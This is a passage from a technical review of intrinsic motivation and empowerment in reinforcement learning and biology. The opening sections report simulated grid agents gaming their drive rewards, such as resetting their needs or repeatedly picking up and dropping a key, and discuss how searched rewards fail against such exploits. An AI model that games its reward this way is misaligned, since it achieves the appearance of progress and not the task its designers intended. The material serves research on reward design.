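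When needs grew quickly, some agents without a reset repeatedly picked up and dropped the key, because each pickup relieved a need. At one growth rate, 18 of 20 agents did this. This was not tampering, since the agents really were picking up the key, but it did not help with the task.

### Searching for drives that work

Metoyer chose those needs by hand. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) asked whether a search could find better ones and whether they would resist the reset. The method follows the optimal-reward framework of Singh and colleagues but replaces fitness with success at a task.

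The candidates had four needs: to see a new view, pick something up, drop it, and open or close a door or box. For each need, three parameters set its weight in the drive, how much an event relieved it, and how fast it grew back. A weight could be negative, in which case relieving the need lowered the agent's reward.

CMA-ES, the evolutionary algorithm that Abrantes and colleagues used as a comparison, tried 120 candidates, and a random search tried another 120. Each candidate was used to train three agents on each of two tasks. Including runs to retest the finalists, the two searches took 1,560 training runs. The learning score was the average success rate over all of training, so agents that learned sooner scored higher.

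Metoyer then tested the selected rewards in new runs, including on a task that the search had never used:

| Reward | Score, first training task | Score, second training task | Score, held-out task | Runs solved, held-out task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected by CMA-ES | 0.837 | 0.349 | 0.457 | 4 of 20 |
| Selected by random search | 0.867 | 0.294 | 0.298 | 0 of 20 |
| Task reward only | 0.286 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0 of 20 |
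| Task reward plus a bonus for new views | 0.603 | 0.006 | 0.064 | 0 of 20 |
| Earlier hand-designed needs | 0.903 | 0.073 | 0.768 | 20 of 20 |

Before the search began, Metoyer publicly registered three comparisons for the held-out task: the reward selected by CMA-ES against random search, the task reward alone and the bonus for new views. The CMA-ES reward did better in all three. Agents trained with it learned much more than the others, but only 4 of 20 met the standard for solving the task.

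With the hand-designed reward, the agent solved the held-out task in every run, but that reward used information about the task that the others lacked. It counted only picking up a key and opening the locked door, while the searched rewards counted any object and any door. It also included a need to open the door, which kept growing until the agent opened it. The selected reward gave credit only for the first door or box the agent opened in each episode, which may have been the wrong one. On the second training task, where the hand-designed reward included no special information about keys and doors, the agent did much worse with it than with the selected reward.

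Metoyer retrained the CMA-ES reward on the first task with and without a free reset action. The reset lowered its score from 0.829 to 0.136 and the number of runs solved from 20 to 4. The score with the reset was below the 0.286 from the task reward alone, but those two sets of runs used different random seeds, and Metoyer did not test the difference.

### Why selection did not prevent tampering

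The search included no resets, so two rewards that taught the task equally well received the same score, even if only one of them would have survived a reset.

The same features may have made the rewards both useful and vulnerable to the reset. Since every need starts at 0.5, a reset at the first step gives a reward equal to a quarter of the sum of the four weights. For the selected reward this was 0.64, and because the value was positive, Metoyer predicted the collapse before running the test. But candidates with positive weights on pickups and doors also tended to do better in the search. If the search had included the reset, it might have found rewards that resisted it but led to slower learning, or no good reward of this form.

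Metoyer recommends including foreseeable exploits in the search but has not tested this, and it would not help with unforeseen ones. The success of the 0.1 penalty suggests that the designer could instead keep the reward and penalize tampering, but this also requires knowing what to penalize.

Both studies are preprints by a single author, and they cover a few small grid tasks and one learning algorithm. Metoyer did not vary how strongly the algorithm encouraged random behaviour, which could matter a great deal when the failure is acting almost at random. Only one held-out task supports the claim that searched rewards transfer to new tasks. The reset test of the searched reward used one reward on one task. In the earlier study, 9 of Metoyer's 23 hypotheses failed.

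The needs in these experiments were also unconnected to survival. An agent that reset its need to pick things up suffered no harm except missing the goal. An animal that turned off its hunger without eating would starve, so selection would act against any common way of doing this. But that selection could begin only once animals had a way to do it, and it would be weak if they usually bred before the harm set in.

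## Empowerment: definition and calculation

A homeostatic reward needs a list of bodily variables and a set point for each, and these differ between species. In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a measure meant to work the same way for any animal or robot. They had noticed that many things worth having give their owner more options. A bacterium surrounded by sugar lives longer and can reach more places, a high-ranking chimpanzee has a wider choice of mates, and a person with money can do more things.

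Klyubin and colleagues used information theory, which Claude Shannon developed to study communication, to measure how much an agent's actions can determine what it later senses. Counting the agent's actions would not measure this, because some actions have the same result as others and some have results the agent cannot predict.

### Entropy, mutual information and channel capacity

Entropy measures uncertainty. If a sensor reading S has several possible values with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its entropy in bits is

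H(S) = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and a draw from four equally likely outcomes has 2 bits. Flipping a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of only about 0.47 bits, because one can usually guess the result.

Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For an action A and a later sensor reading S it is

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

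where H(S | A) is the average uncertainty about the reading that remains once the action is known. Mutual information is high only if the agent's readings vary and its actions explain the variation. Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, give the example of a television showing random noise. The picture has very high entropy, but nothing the viewer does changes it, so the mutual information is zero.

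Mutual information also depends on how often the agent takes each action. If the agent always goes left, the mutual information is zero, even in an open field. Channel capacity removes this dependence because it is the largest mutual information that any choice of action probabilities could produce. Engineers use channel capacity to calculate how much information a noisy line can carry.

### The definition

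Klyubin and colleagues treat the agent's next n actions as the message and its sensor reading after the last action as the received signal. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel:

empowerment of state s = the largest I(A₁, …, Aₙ; S) over all probabilities for the action sequences

where S is the reading after n steps, starting from s. The number n is the horizon.

The calculation must use the effects of actions, not just correlations. If a vole hides whenever it hears a hawk, hiding will often come just before the sight of a hawk, but it does not cause the hawk to appear. In their review of the early work, a chapter also called *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) therefore define the probabilities by what would happen if the agent chose its actions freely.

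Four small cases, each with a horizon of one step, show how the measure behaves:

| Situation | Empowerment in bits |
|---|---|
| Open grid cell, four reliable moves | 2 |
| Corner cell, two of the four moves fail | log₂ 3, about 1.58 |
| Two-way switch that obeys 90% of the time | about 0.53 |
| Dead agent | 0 |

The open cell example comes from Belikov's *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Each move leads to a different cell, so the agent can produce four different readings, and log₂ 4 is 2. In the corner, two moves fail and leave the agent where it is, so it can produce only three readings, and log₂ 3 is about 1.58. If it chose all four moves equally often, it would stay put half the time and the mutual information would be 1.5 bits. To reach 1.58, it must make the three readings equally likely. In any world without randomness, empowerment is the logarithm of the number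 of states the agent can reach, as *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) also explains.

If the agent sets the switch to on and off equally often, the lamp's state has an entropy of 1 bit. Knowing the setting still leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so empowerment is 0.53 bits. A switch that obeys half the time gives the agent no control, but one that obeys only 10% of the time is just as empowering as one that obeys 90% of the time, because the agent can press the opposite of what it wants.

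Klyubin and colleagues suggest treating death as a state in which every action has the same effect, which reduces empowerment to zero.

### A property of a situation, a body and its sensors

Empowerment depends on what an agent could do, regardless of what it actually does. A vole that sits still in an open field has as much empowerment there as one that runs about. As Belikov points out, an agent cannot raise the empowerment of its present state by following a different policy, so it can gain empowerment only by moving to a state that has more.

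An agent's empowerment depends on its body, which determines the actions it can take, and on its sensors, because only effects the agent can perceive count. If a person can make a particular neuron fire but never perceives a result, this adds nothing to their empowerment, even if a neurosurgeon could observe the neuron firing.

The companion paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, demonstrates the role of sensors with a box on an endless grid. The agent can move to any of the four neighbouring cells or stay put. Without a box, it can reach 61 cells within five steps, so its five-step empowerment is log₂ 61, or about 5.93 bits, everywhere. The box changes this as follows:

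- If the box cannot move, it blocks some routes, and empowerment falls slightly near it, to as little as 5.86 bits. Seeing the box makes no difference.
- If the agent can push the box and see where it is, empowerment rises near the box to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can now control two positions.
- If the agent can push the box but not see it, empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere, as if there were no box.

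Empowerment can also depend on what an agent knows about its present situation. Suppose a lamp switch works normally in half of all rooms and in reverse in the others. An agent that knows which kind of room it is in has 1 bit of empowerment, while one that doesn't know has none, since either setting turns the lamp on half the time. Salge and colleagues report that, in general, an agent that knows more about its state has at least as much empowerment on average as one that knows less.

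Designers often choose the sensors. The formula in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) includes a separate term for this choice, which selects the parts of the future state used to calculate empowerment. The same robot in the same place can therefore have very different empowerment depending on what its designer chose to measure.

### Counting several steps together

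Some effects appear only after several actions. In an example from Belikov, an agent chooses 0 or 1 twice. Its sensor reads 0 after the first choice. After the second, it reads 1 if the two choices differed and 0 if they were the same (the XOR of the choices).

The first choice has no visible effect, so its one-step empowerment is 0. If the agent made that choice at random and has forgotten it, the second choice does not determine the final reading either, so the one-step values add up to 0 bits. But an agent that plans both choices together can produce either reading, so its two-step empowerment is 1 bit.

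With a longer horizon, empowerment also reflects more of the surroundings. Klyubin and colleagues calculated it in a 10-by-10-cell maze. With a horizon of one step, it depended only on the walls next to the agent and ranged from 1 to 2.32 bits. With ten steps, it ranged from 4.50 to 6.41 bits and was highest roughly where the average distance to the rest of the maze was shortest. A calculation limited to ten steps gave information about the whole maze. Salge and colleagues caution that nobody knows in general when this works, and it fails if something important lies just beyond the horizon.

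The horizon can also be too long. With 100 steps, the agent could reach all 100 cells from any starting cell, so every cell would have the same empowerment, log₂ 100, or about 6.64 bits. Empowerment would then give the agent no reason to prefer one cell to another.

In the original, open-loop definition, the agent fixes the whole sequence of actions in advance. In closed-loop empowerment, it can respond to what it sees as it acts. Suppose that after the agent's first step, a coin toss decides whether the switch works normally or in reverse, and the agent can see which. With a fixed sequence, the agent has no control over the lamp, but if it can look before pressing, its empowerment is 1 bit. In 2013, Salge and colleagues expected the difference between the open-loop and closed-loop values to be small in most cases. Several recent papers use the closed-loop form, including *Goal Revelation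 as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026), which measures the influence of a person who watches what happens while acting.

### Moving towards higher empowerment

The simplest way to use empowerment is greedy control. The agent predicts the state each available action would lead to, calculates that state's empowerment, and takes the action with the highest value. If an action could lead to several states, the agent averages their empowerment. For example, a vole choosing between a dead end with 1 bit of empowerment and a tunnel crossing with 2.32 bits would go to the crossing.

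The agent calculates these values by considering many action sequences without carrying them out. *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (2026) observes that standard controllers therefore need two sets of action probabilities, one for testing possible sequences and one for acting, and proposes a method that combines them.

A greedy agent in a maze stops at the first cell that has more empowerment than its neighbours, even if cells further away have more. Reinforcement learning can avoid this by using the empowerment of each state as the reward and maximising the discounted total. The agent can then learn to cross an area of low empowerment to reach one where it is higher.

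Klyubin and colleagues also describe a second way to raise empowerment: changing the agent's sensors or its actuators (the parts it acts with). They tested this with an evolutionary algorithm on an endless grid, where a source at the centre gave off a signal that weakened with distance. In the first experiment, the agent could stay put or move one cell at a time. Its sensor compared the signal at up to 20 points around the agent and output the point where it was strongest.

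The algorithm added and removed sampling points at random and kept the sensors that gave the highest four-step empowerment, minus a tiny penalty for each point. In a second experiment the sensor was fixed, with 16 possible readings, and the algorithm instead selected up to ten actions, each moving the agent by at most four cells in each direction. The researchers repeated both experiments for six starting positions:

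| Cells east and north of the source | Bits with the best evolved sensor | Bits with the best evolved actuator |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 4.32 | 4.00 |
| 10, 0 | 4.32 | 4.00 |
| 10, 10 | 3.91 | 4.00 |
| 20, 0 | 3.25 | 2.81 |
| 20, 10 | 2.86 | 2.81 |
| 20, 20 | 2.81 | 2.81 |

The highest values in both columns are the maximum the sensors allow, since log₂ 20 is 4.32 and log₂ 16 is 4. Near the source, the evolved sensors roughly reported the agent's position relative to it. Further away, where four small steps hardly change the distance, they reported only its direction. The algorithm produced this difference without any instruction about position or direction.

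Close to the source, four actions were enough to control the fixed sensor completely. Further away, the agent could not travel far enough to produce every reading, and evolution reduced its actions to two or three. Many different actuators did equally well, so empowerment constrained the actions less than it constrained the sensors.

These experiments used empowerment as the fitness function, so they show that an evolutionary search can increase empowerment, but they don't show that natural selection does.

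### Exact calculation

Without randomness, one can calculate empowerment by counting the states the agent can reach. With randomness, the standard method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published separately in 1972. It finds the best action probabilities in repeated steps:

1. Give every action or action sequence the same probability.
2. For each action a, calculate d(a), the average of log₂ (p(s | a) / p(s)) over the readings that may follow it. Here p(s | a) is the probability of reading s after that action, and p(s) is its overall probability.
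3. Multiply the probability of each action by 2 to the power d(a), then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the average of d(a), which is the estimate of empowerment, stops changing.

In the corner cell, the two moves that work each lead to a reading with an overall probability of 1/4, so their d is 2. The two failed moves lead to a reading with a probability of 1/2, so their d is 1. The first estimate is therefore 1.5 bits. Step 3 raises the probability of each working move to 1/3 and lowers that of each failed move to 1/6. The three readings are now equally likely, and the next estimate is the correct value, 1.58 bits.

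This method needs the probability of every result, and the number of action sequences grows exponentially with the horizon. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) gives the number of sequences as the number of actions to the power n, where n is the horizon in steps. An agent with five actions and a horizon of ten steps has almost 9.8 million sequences to consider.

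### Guessing the action from its result

Larger problems require an estimate. One method uses the fact that mutual information is the same in both directions, so it also measures how much the result reveals about the action. A neural network called an inverse model sees the states before and after an action and guesses which action the agent took. The agent's reward for the step is

r = log₂ q(a | s, s′) − log₂ π(a | s)

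where q is the probability that the model gives to the action actually taken, and π is the probability with which the policy chose it. If an agent in the open cell chooses its four moves equally often and the model always identifies the move, the reward is log₂ 1 − log₂ ¼ = 2 bits. If the model gives the right move a probability of only one half, the reward is 1 bit.

The average reward cannot exceed the true empowerment, but it can be lower if the model's guesses are poor or the policy does not use the best action probabilities. In the corner, choosing each move equally often earns an average of 1.5 bits even with a perfect model, because the two failed moves are indistinguishable.

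Belikov explains that predicting the action is usually easier than predicting the next state, because often only a few actions could have led from one state to another, while many states could come next. In the multi-step form, the model has to predict the whole action sequence from its final result.

### Continuous actions without noise

If an agent can choose any number as its action and its sensor reads the result exactly, its empowerment is infinite. For example, a robot that moved exactly 0.372 metres and measured the distance perfectly could encode three digits in the movement, and each further digit would add about 3.3 bits.

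Noise prevents this by making very similar actions indistinguishable. In the simplest case, the agent's pushes vary with variance P, the sensor adds random errors with variance N, and both follow a bell curve. The capacity is then

½ log₂(1 + P / N)

Empowerment is 2 bits when the signal power P is 15 times the noise power N, and 4 bits when P is 255 times N. It grows without limit as N approaches zero or if the agent's actions can be arbitrarily strong, so the designer must limit the strength of actions too.

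In a simulation without noise, the calculated empowerment may still be finite because the program considers only a finite set of actions. But every action then leads to a slightly different sensor reading, so almost every state gets the same empowerment, the logarithm of the number of actions. Grouping the readings into a few broad ranges avoids this but introduces other errors. For example, if a sensor rounds positions to whole numbers, an agent that moves in steps of 0.2 seems to have more control at 1.5, where a small move changes the rounded number, than at 1.0.

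The size of the noise sets how different two results must be to count as separate options. *C-STEP* (2026) argues that the size of the noise does not affect which state has the most empowerment, because more noise lowers the empowerment of every state equally. This is a good approximation when the noise is very small compared with the effects of the actions, but larger noise can change the ranking.

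### Sensitive dynamics and the pendulum

*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) extended the calculation to continuous states and to agents that have to learn how their world works, but it still used a limited list of actions. Tiomkin and colleagues developed a faster method for continuous actions that are small. They first calculate the path the system would follow if the agent did nothing, then how much a small push at each moment would change the later states. These effects separate into independent directions, and the empowerment is the largest possible value of

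½ log₂(1 + ρ₁P₁) + ½ log₂(1 + ρ₂P₂) + …

where ρ₁ measures how strongly the future responds to pushes in the first direction compared with the noise, and P₁ is the share of the agent's total power P spent on that direction.

Empowerment is therefore high where small actions have large effects. Physicists measure a system's sensitivity by its Lyapunov exponents, the rates at which paths that start close together move apart. Tiomkin and colleagues showed that, over long horizons, a version of their measure gives these exponents for the directions the agent can control.

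A pendulum on a motor illustrates the connection. When it is balanced upright, a slight push to either side soon changes its position a lot, but when it hangs down, gravity counteracts every push. Tiomkin and colleagues simulated a 1-kilogram, 1-metre pendulum whose motor could apply at most 1 newton metre of torque, about a tenth of what it would need to lift the pendulum straight up.

The controller used a half-second horizon and at each step chose the torque that led to the highest empowerment. It swung the pendulum back and forth until the pendulum reached the top after about 13 seconds, then held it there with very small torques. It received no reward for keeping the pendulum upright. The same method raised and balanced a double pendulum, as well as a pole on a moving cart. But the controller was given the equations of motion in advance. The researchers also doubt that greedy control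 could handle a system as complex as a humanoid robot.

According to Salge and colleagues, the greedy method does not get stuck on the way up because a pendulum cannot stop mid-swing, and its momentum carries it through states with less empowerment.

They also found that the result depends on the strength of the motor. With enough power, hanging down became a state of high empowerment and the pendulum stayed there. Two invented states show how. In state X, the future responds strongly to pushes in one direction, with ρ = 10, and not at all in the other. In state Y, it responds moderately in both, with ρ = 5 for each. At a total power of 0.2, empowerment is 0.79 bits in X and 0.58 in Y. At a power of 10, it is 3.33 bits in X and 4.70 in Y. The weak agent therefore prefers X and the strong one prefers Y.

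### Estimates from learned skills

Recent methods estimate empowerment from skills, which are policies an agent learns for producing different results. If eight skills lead to clearly different futures from a state, the agent has at least 3 bits of empowerment there. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to train two policies together. The first policy carries out the skills, and a network predicts which skill it was using from the starting state and a later state. The more reliable the predictions, the higher the estimated empowerment of the starting state. The second policy receives this estimate as its reward and learns to reach states from which the skills lead to many different futures.

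Ji and colleagues tested the method with a simulated ant that could kick a ball, a gripper with three cubes, and a version of the survival game Crafter with 17 actions. Earlier learning methods had mostly worked in small or simple worlds. They report that agents in Crafter learned, without being rewarded for it, to make and use tools and to build houses at night, when enemies appear.

For Crafter, however, the researchers counted only effects on the agent's inventory, the items it carries. Otherwise the agent could have gained empowerment by precisely controlling its own health, including learning to make itself less healthy. This choice probably explains some of the agent's tendency to gather materials and make tools.

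*Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (Garg, Myers and colleagues, 2026) estimates empowerment from recordings of past behaviour alone. The method learns which future states each skill would lead to, and adjusts the skills to make those states as different from one another as possible. The paper reports that adding the estimate to an agent's training improved its exploration in tasks where rewards were rare.

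Without noise, the empowerment estimate reaches its maximum whenever no two skills pass through the same state, even if their paths are almost identical. Garg and colleagues therefore add a fixed amount of noise to the actions, which makes similar paths overlap.

These estimates depend on what the agent has learned to do. A vole that can swim but has never tried would treat a river as a barrier and underestimate its empowerment on the bank.

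## Whether empowerment tracks fitness

A vole gains empowerment when it moves from a dead end to a tunnel crossing, and loses all of it when a hawk kills it. Neither change depends on the vole's offspring. But if empowerment usually rises and falls with an animal's chances of leaving descendants, selection might favour animals that seek it. They could learn from changes in empowerment every day, whereas a reward for offspring would come only once per litter.

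### The case for keeping options open

Salge and colleagues treat empowerment as a measure of how well prepared someone is for whatever comes, and preparedness as a sign of future fitness. They draw on everyday preferences. Most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle to open, and they don't decide this by imagining their whole future with and without it. Most would also rather be rich than poor, healthy than sick, and free than in prison. Salge and colleagues think the preferred states all leave a person better prepared.

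Klyubin and colleagues also argue that births and deaths give evolution too little feedback to fit an animal's behaviour to every situation separately. Evolution could instead build in a general sense of which situations are good, much as it built in pain. Empowerment could play a similar role because an animal needs to know only what its own actions do nearby to estimate it. A lineage could also keep this motive while evolving new limbs or senses.

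The argument works when an animal is equally likely to need any of the places in question. Suppose a vole will need to reach one of 16 places tomorrow, each with probability 1/16. It can reach eight of them from a tunnel crossing and two from a dead end, so its chance of success is 1/2 from the crossing and 1/8 from the dead end. Empowerment is 3 bits at the crossing and 1 bit at the dead end, so it ranks them correctly.

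Now suppose the vole needs to reach its nest half the time, and only the dead end leads there. The rest of the time, it is equally likely to need any of the other 15 places. The chance of success is about 0.27 from the crossing and 0.53 from the dead end, but empowerment is still higher at the crossing. Empowerment counts every distinguishable outcome equally, so it is a good guide only when an animal can't predict which outcomes will matter.

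Maximising empowerment also gives an animal a reason to avoid death, but it can lead the animal to take the wrong amount of risk. In the foraging models of McNamara and colleagues, a meal that doubles a vole's expected offspring justifies a risk of death of up to 50%. Suppose the meal also doubles the number of states the vole can reach, from 1,024 to 2,048. Empowerment rises only from 10 bits to 11, so a vole that maximised its average empowerment would accept a risk of only about 9%.

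### Three hypotheses

Salge and colleagues sort the claims about empowerment into three hypotheses:

- Behavioural: evolution produced organisms that, when they have no specific goal, behave as if they were maximising their empowerment.
- Evolutionary: adaptation increases the empowerment of organisms.
- Artificial intelligence: empowerment can motivate useful behaviour in artificial agents without a task.

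They say no work on empowerment so far, including their own, is conclusive for any of the three. They also don't claim that animals calculate channel capacities. An animal might only act as if it did, or use a rough substitute.

Most of the measurements concern the third hypothesis. They show that agents built to maximise empowerment move to the middle of mazes and balance pendulums. To test the evolutionary hypothesis, Salge and colleagues suggest evolving agents for some other objective and checking whether their empowerment rises. A world like Kanagawa and Doya's would suit this test because births and deaths alone determine which agents spread there.

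The evolutionary hypothesis depends partly on the resources needed to process information. Fish that live in permanent darkness tend to lose their eyes, and Salge and colleagues expect selection to remove senses that an animal cannot use. But an extra sensor can never lower empowerment, because the agent can ignore it, so empowerment alone gives no reason to lose useless eyes. The reason is the resources needed to grow and run them. Empowerment doesn't include these, so they have to be accounted for separately, as with the small penalty that Klyubin and colleagues applied for each sampling point in their evolved sensors.

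### Salmon, workers and parents

A Pacific salmon returning to its home river stops eating, spawns and dies, usually within weeks. If it stayed at sea, it would live longer and keep its empowerment for longer, but it would leave no descendants. A honeybee worker that stings a mammal usually tears out its own sting and dies. Its empowerment falls to zero, but selection can favour stinging because it protects relatives. Parental care also reduces empowerment, though usually by less. A bird sitting on eggs moves about less freely for weeks and may be an easier target for predators.

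These cases do not contradict the behavioural hypothesis as worded, because spawning, stinging and sitting on eggs are specific goals. But the hypothesis then applies only to the rest of an animal's life, and it is hard to test unless biologists can tell independently when an animal has a specific goal. Otherwise, any behaviour that lowers empowerment could be explained as pursuing one. Even Jacob Cannell, who thinks that most human motives serve empowerment, accepts that organisms motivated only by empowerment would never mate.

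Empowerment tracks fitness best before breeding begins. A young salmon does well to stay alive, grow and keep access to food and shelter, all of which preserve its options. But a salmon at the river mouth that can still turn back has more empowerment than one that has just spawned, so an agent that maximizes only empowerment will put off spawning, the option that matters most for fitness. The survival reward also tracks fitness well before breeding and fails when it is time to breed.

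### Counting the options of descendants

A defender of empowerment could reply that the salmon's options pass to its young. Suppose an adult has 10 bits of empowerment and two of its young survive to adulthood with 10 bits each. If their actions don't interfere with one another, their empowerment adds up to 20 bits, so spawning has doubled the total.

This works because the total is now the number of surviving descendants multiplied by 10. The match with fitness comes almost entirely from counting descendants, which follows from the choice of whose options to add. Covering the honeybee would also require including relatives and deciding how much each counts, a weighting that Hamilton's rule provides and empowerment doesn't. When the new measure differs from a plain count, it can be worse. A hundred descendants with 5 bits each have 500 bits in total, and ten with 60 bits each have 600, so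 the measure ranks the ten higher. But if both kinds survive and breed equally well, selection favours the hundred.

Another version would measure how much the parent's actions affect what its offspring later sense. But by this measure, a parent that can feed, starve or injure a chick has more influence than one that can only feed it.

Animals also would not serve their lineage's empowerment just by pursuing their own. Belikov points out that agents who each maximise their own empowerment do not automatically maximise the group's. He compares such agents to the first cells, which could already communicate and adapt. Complex multicellular organisms appeared much later, possibly after billions of years, and their cells also had to stick together, specialise and limit conflict.

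### Choosing the sensors and the horizon

Giving an animal a sensor for its fitness would not make empowerment track fitness. Suppose a female vole can sense how many living young she has. If she can bring about any number from 0 to 7, the sensor gives her up to 3 bits of empowerment. A vole that always has seven is fitter but gets no empowerment from the sensor. Empowerment rewards control over a quantity, whether the quantity rises or falls, which is why Ji and colleagues left health out of their calculation.

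Whether empowerment tracks fitness also depends on the horizon. A vole that maximizes empowerment over a few minutes has no reason to prepare for winter. If the horizon is longer than any vole can live, the vole will be dead at the end of it whatever it does, so its empowerment is zero in every state. The best horizon is between these extremes and depends on how long the animal's actions take to affect its breeding.

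Natural selection could set both the senses and the horizon by preserving those that led to the most descendants. Empowerment would then be one candidate in the search for an optimal reward that Singh and colleagues described. It would be useful to compare empowerment with a few evolved settings to an evolved list of rewards for food, warmth and safety. If a designer picks the settings by hand, the designer has to supply the knowledge about fitness that empowerment was supposed to replace.

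### Toys and empty messages

Empowerment can also fail for reasons unrelated to breeding. Belikov describes an agent that finds a switch with many settings. Suppose the switch has 256 settings and the agent can see which one it has chosen. Turning the switch gives the agent 8 bits of empowerment, compared with 2 bits for a step in an open grid cell, so the agent stays by the switch and explores nothing else. Belikov compares this to the appeal of computer games, which offer many different states and respond reliably to the player.

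His other examples have the same structure. A robot with a notebook can gain empowerment by filling it with random symbols, because the robot's actions can later be read from the notebook. Ten entries from an alphabet of eight symbols provide 30 bits, even if they record nothing. Empowerment also gives an agent that can change the pixels of an image no reason to prefer a picture to noise.

Two agents can provide this kind of reward for each other. Suppose they take turns choosing one of 16 messages, and the listener always repeats what it heard. The speaker's choice determines the reply, so each speaker has 4 bits of empowerment. Both receive the maximum reward for sending messages at random, even if the messages don't refer to food, danger or anything else.

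### Making the habit unsustainable

Belikov thinks that all rewards based on information have this weakness and that changing the agent probably won't fix it. People who love computer games still have to stop and eat, so he proposes adding a similar limit to the agent's environment.

In his design, every action uses energy and food restores it. The action that the agent's body actually carries out is

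m(e) × chosen action + σ(e) × random noise

where e is the agent's energy. As energy falls, m falls and the agent gets weaker, while σ rises and its movements become less predictable. Food brings no reward directly. It matters because a hungry agent has less control. Suppose that a well-fed agent's signal is 15 times as strong as the noise, which gives it 2 bits. If hunger halves the size of its movements and doubles the variance of the noise, its empowerment falls to about 0.76 bits. The agent therefore gets a reason to eat without a set point for energy.

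Whether it eats in time depends on how far ahead it looks. Suppose playing with a toy earns 8 bits per step, and a full store of energy lasts 100 steps. Finding food and returning to the toy takes 20 steps, at 2 bits each. When the agent has 20 steps of energy left, it can play on until it loses all control, or go for food and repeat the cycle:

| Discount factor | Value of playing on | Value of going for food |
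|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | about 70 | about 27 |
| 0.99 | about 146 | about 628 |

The agent plays with the toy until it is helpless when the discount factor is lower. A higher discount factor leads it to keep itself fed, but it still spends four fifths of its time on the toy. Energy limits can therefore prevent the agent from fixating on the toy permanently without removing its attraction to it.

Other agents might also break up such habits by competing for toys or making their effects less predictable. Belikov notes that this would fail if the other agents were easy to predict, or if the agents divided up the toys and left one another alone. An agent short of energy might stop answering messages, which would lower its partner's empowerment.

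Belikov proposes testing the idea in a world of predators and prey, with versions that include a controllable toy, a source of noise or a communication channel. He would record how much time agents spend on toys, how much ground they cover and how low their energy gets before they hunt. In a control version, low energy would not affect their actions, since an agent might chase prey simply because prey is interesting to influence. He reports no results. Success would show that agents seeking empowerment can keep themselves fed, but not that they would reproduce.

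### Do people seek empowerment?

Some of the evidence about people comes from experiments with infants in the 1970s, which *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (Yiu, Allen and colleagues, 2025) reviews. Researchers tied a ribbon between a baby's foot and a mobile above the crib, and babies as young as three months kicked to make the mobile move. In similar experiments, babies kept acting after they had largely stopped looking at the result, and they smiled when they caused the effect but not when it happened by itself. In a 2023 study, babies alternated between kicking and lying still, which gave them less movement to watch but would have helped them learn how much of the movement depended on their kicks.

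Yiu and colleagues also ran a more direct test with 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults. Participants watched three machines turn one star into another. The first always made the same size of star. The second made a large, medium or small star depending on which slot the narrator used, and the third made the three sizes at random. The machine whose slots controlled the size gives log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits of empowerment, and the other two give none.

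When asked which machine they would keep for work, to make new things, 49% of children and 75% of adults chose the one with working slots. For play, 59% of adults chose it, but only 31% of children did, about the rate expected by chance. The play question is the better test of whether people value control for its own sake, because the work question gives them a practical reason to want it. Only the adults showed a clear preference for control when choosing for play. Both groups also chose the random machine more often for play than for work, which empowerment can't explain.

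In a second experiment, with 66 children and 60 adults, each machine let the user control either the size or the brightness of the stars while the other feature varied at random. When asked which machine they would use to make bigger things, 73% of children and 80% of adults chose the one that controlled size. They could evidently recognise which machine gave useful control, but they already knew the goal from the question.

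The largest study, *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023), analysed 4.7 million attempts to combine elements by 29,493 players of the online game Little Alchemy 2. Players start with water, fire, earth and air, and can create as many as 720 others by combining elements in pairs. The study defined an element's empowerment as the number of different elements it can help to create, a simpler measure than channel capacity. For example, "human" leads to 83 elements and "alien" to only one.

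Players don't know these numbers in advance, so the researchers used neural networks to estimate what people might guess from the words' meanings. They then tried to predict which combination a player had chosen, given the real choice and a random alternative. They compared empowerment with uncertainty, a preference for elements the player had rarely used. To test whether meaning mattered, they made two smaller games with identical rules. Tiny Alchemy kept the familiar names and pictures, while Tiny Pixels had scrambled pictures and invented names.

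| | Little Alchemy 2 | Tiny Alchemy | Tiny Pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 29,493 | 97 | 98 |
| Average number of attempts | 158 | 466 | 159 |
| Weight on empowerment | 0.38 | 0.30 | −0.05 |
| Weight on uncertainty | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Players seem to have used their knowledge of the world to judge which elements would be useful later. Those who had just made an element with many uses were also more likely to keep playing.

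Some of empowerment's effect on players' choices comes from players avoiding combinations that produce nothing. When Brändle and colleagues compared each choice only with alternatives that had the same immediate result, success or failure, the weight on empowerment was 0.08. That analysis used the game's true combinations instead of the networks' estimates, so this weight is not exactly comparable with the earlier one, but the remaining effect is small. Planning could also explain the effect more simply. The game consists of making new elements, so anyone who wants to make many of them should prefer elements that lead to others. The data can't separate such planning from a desire for options in themselves.

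In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) let adults and children play the survival game Crafter for up to 20 minutes without telling them what to aim for. Players who unlocked more of the game's achievements had also visited a wider variety of states and had higher empowerment. Variety rose quickly and then levelled off, whereas empowerment kept rising. The researchers suggest that novelty may be a better guide early in exploration and control a better one later.

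The researchers calculated each player's empowerment from the results that player had seen, and treated untried actions as giving no control. Someone who tried more things would therefore tend to score higher on both empowerment and achievements, whatever their motive. The researchers also trained artificial agents for comparison, but rewarded none of them for empowerment.

These studies make it plausible that people enjoy and seek control, especially when they understand their surroundings. None of them measured whether people who seek more control survive longer or have more children.

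### Empowering people instead of learning their values

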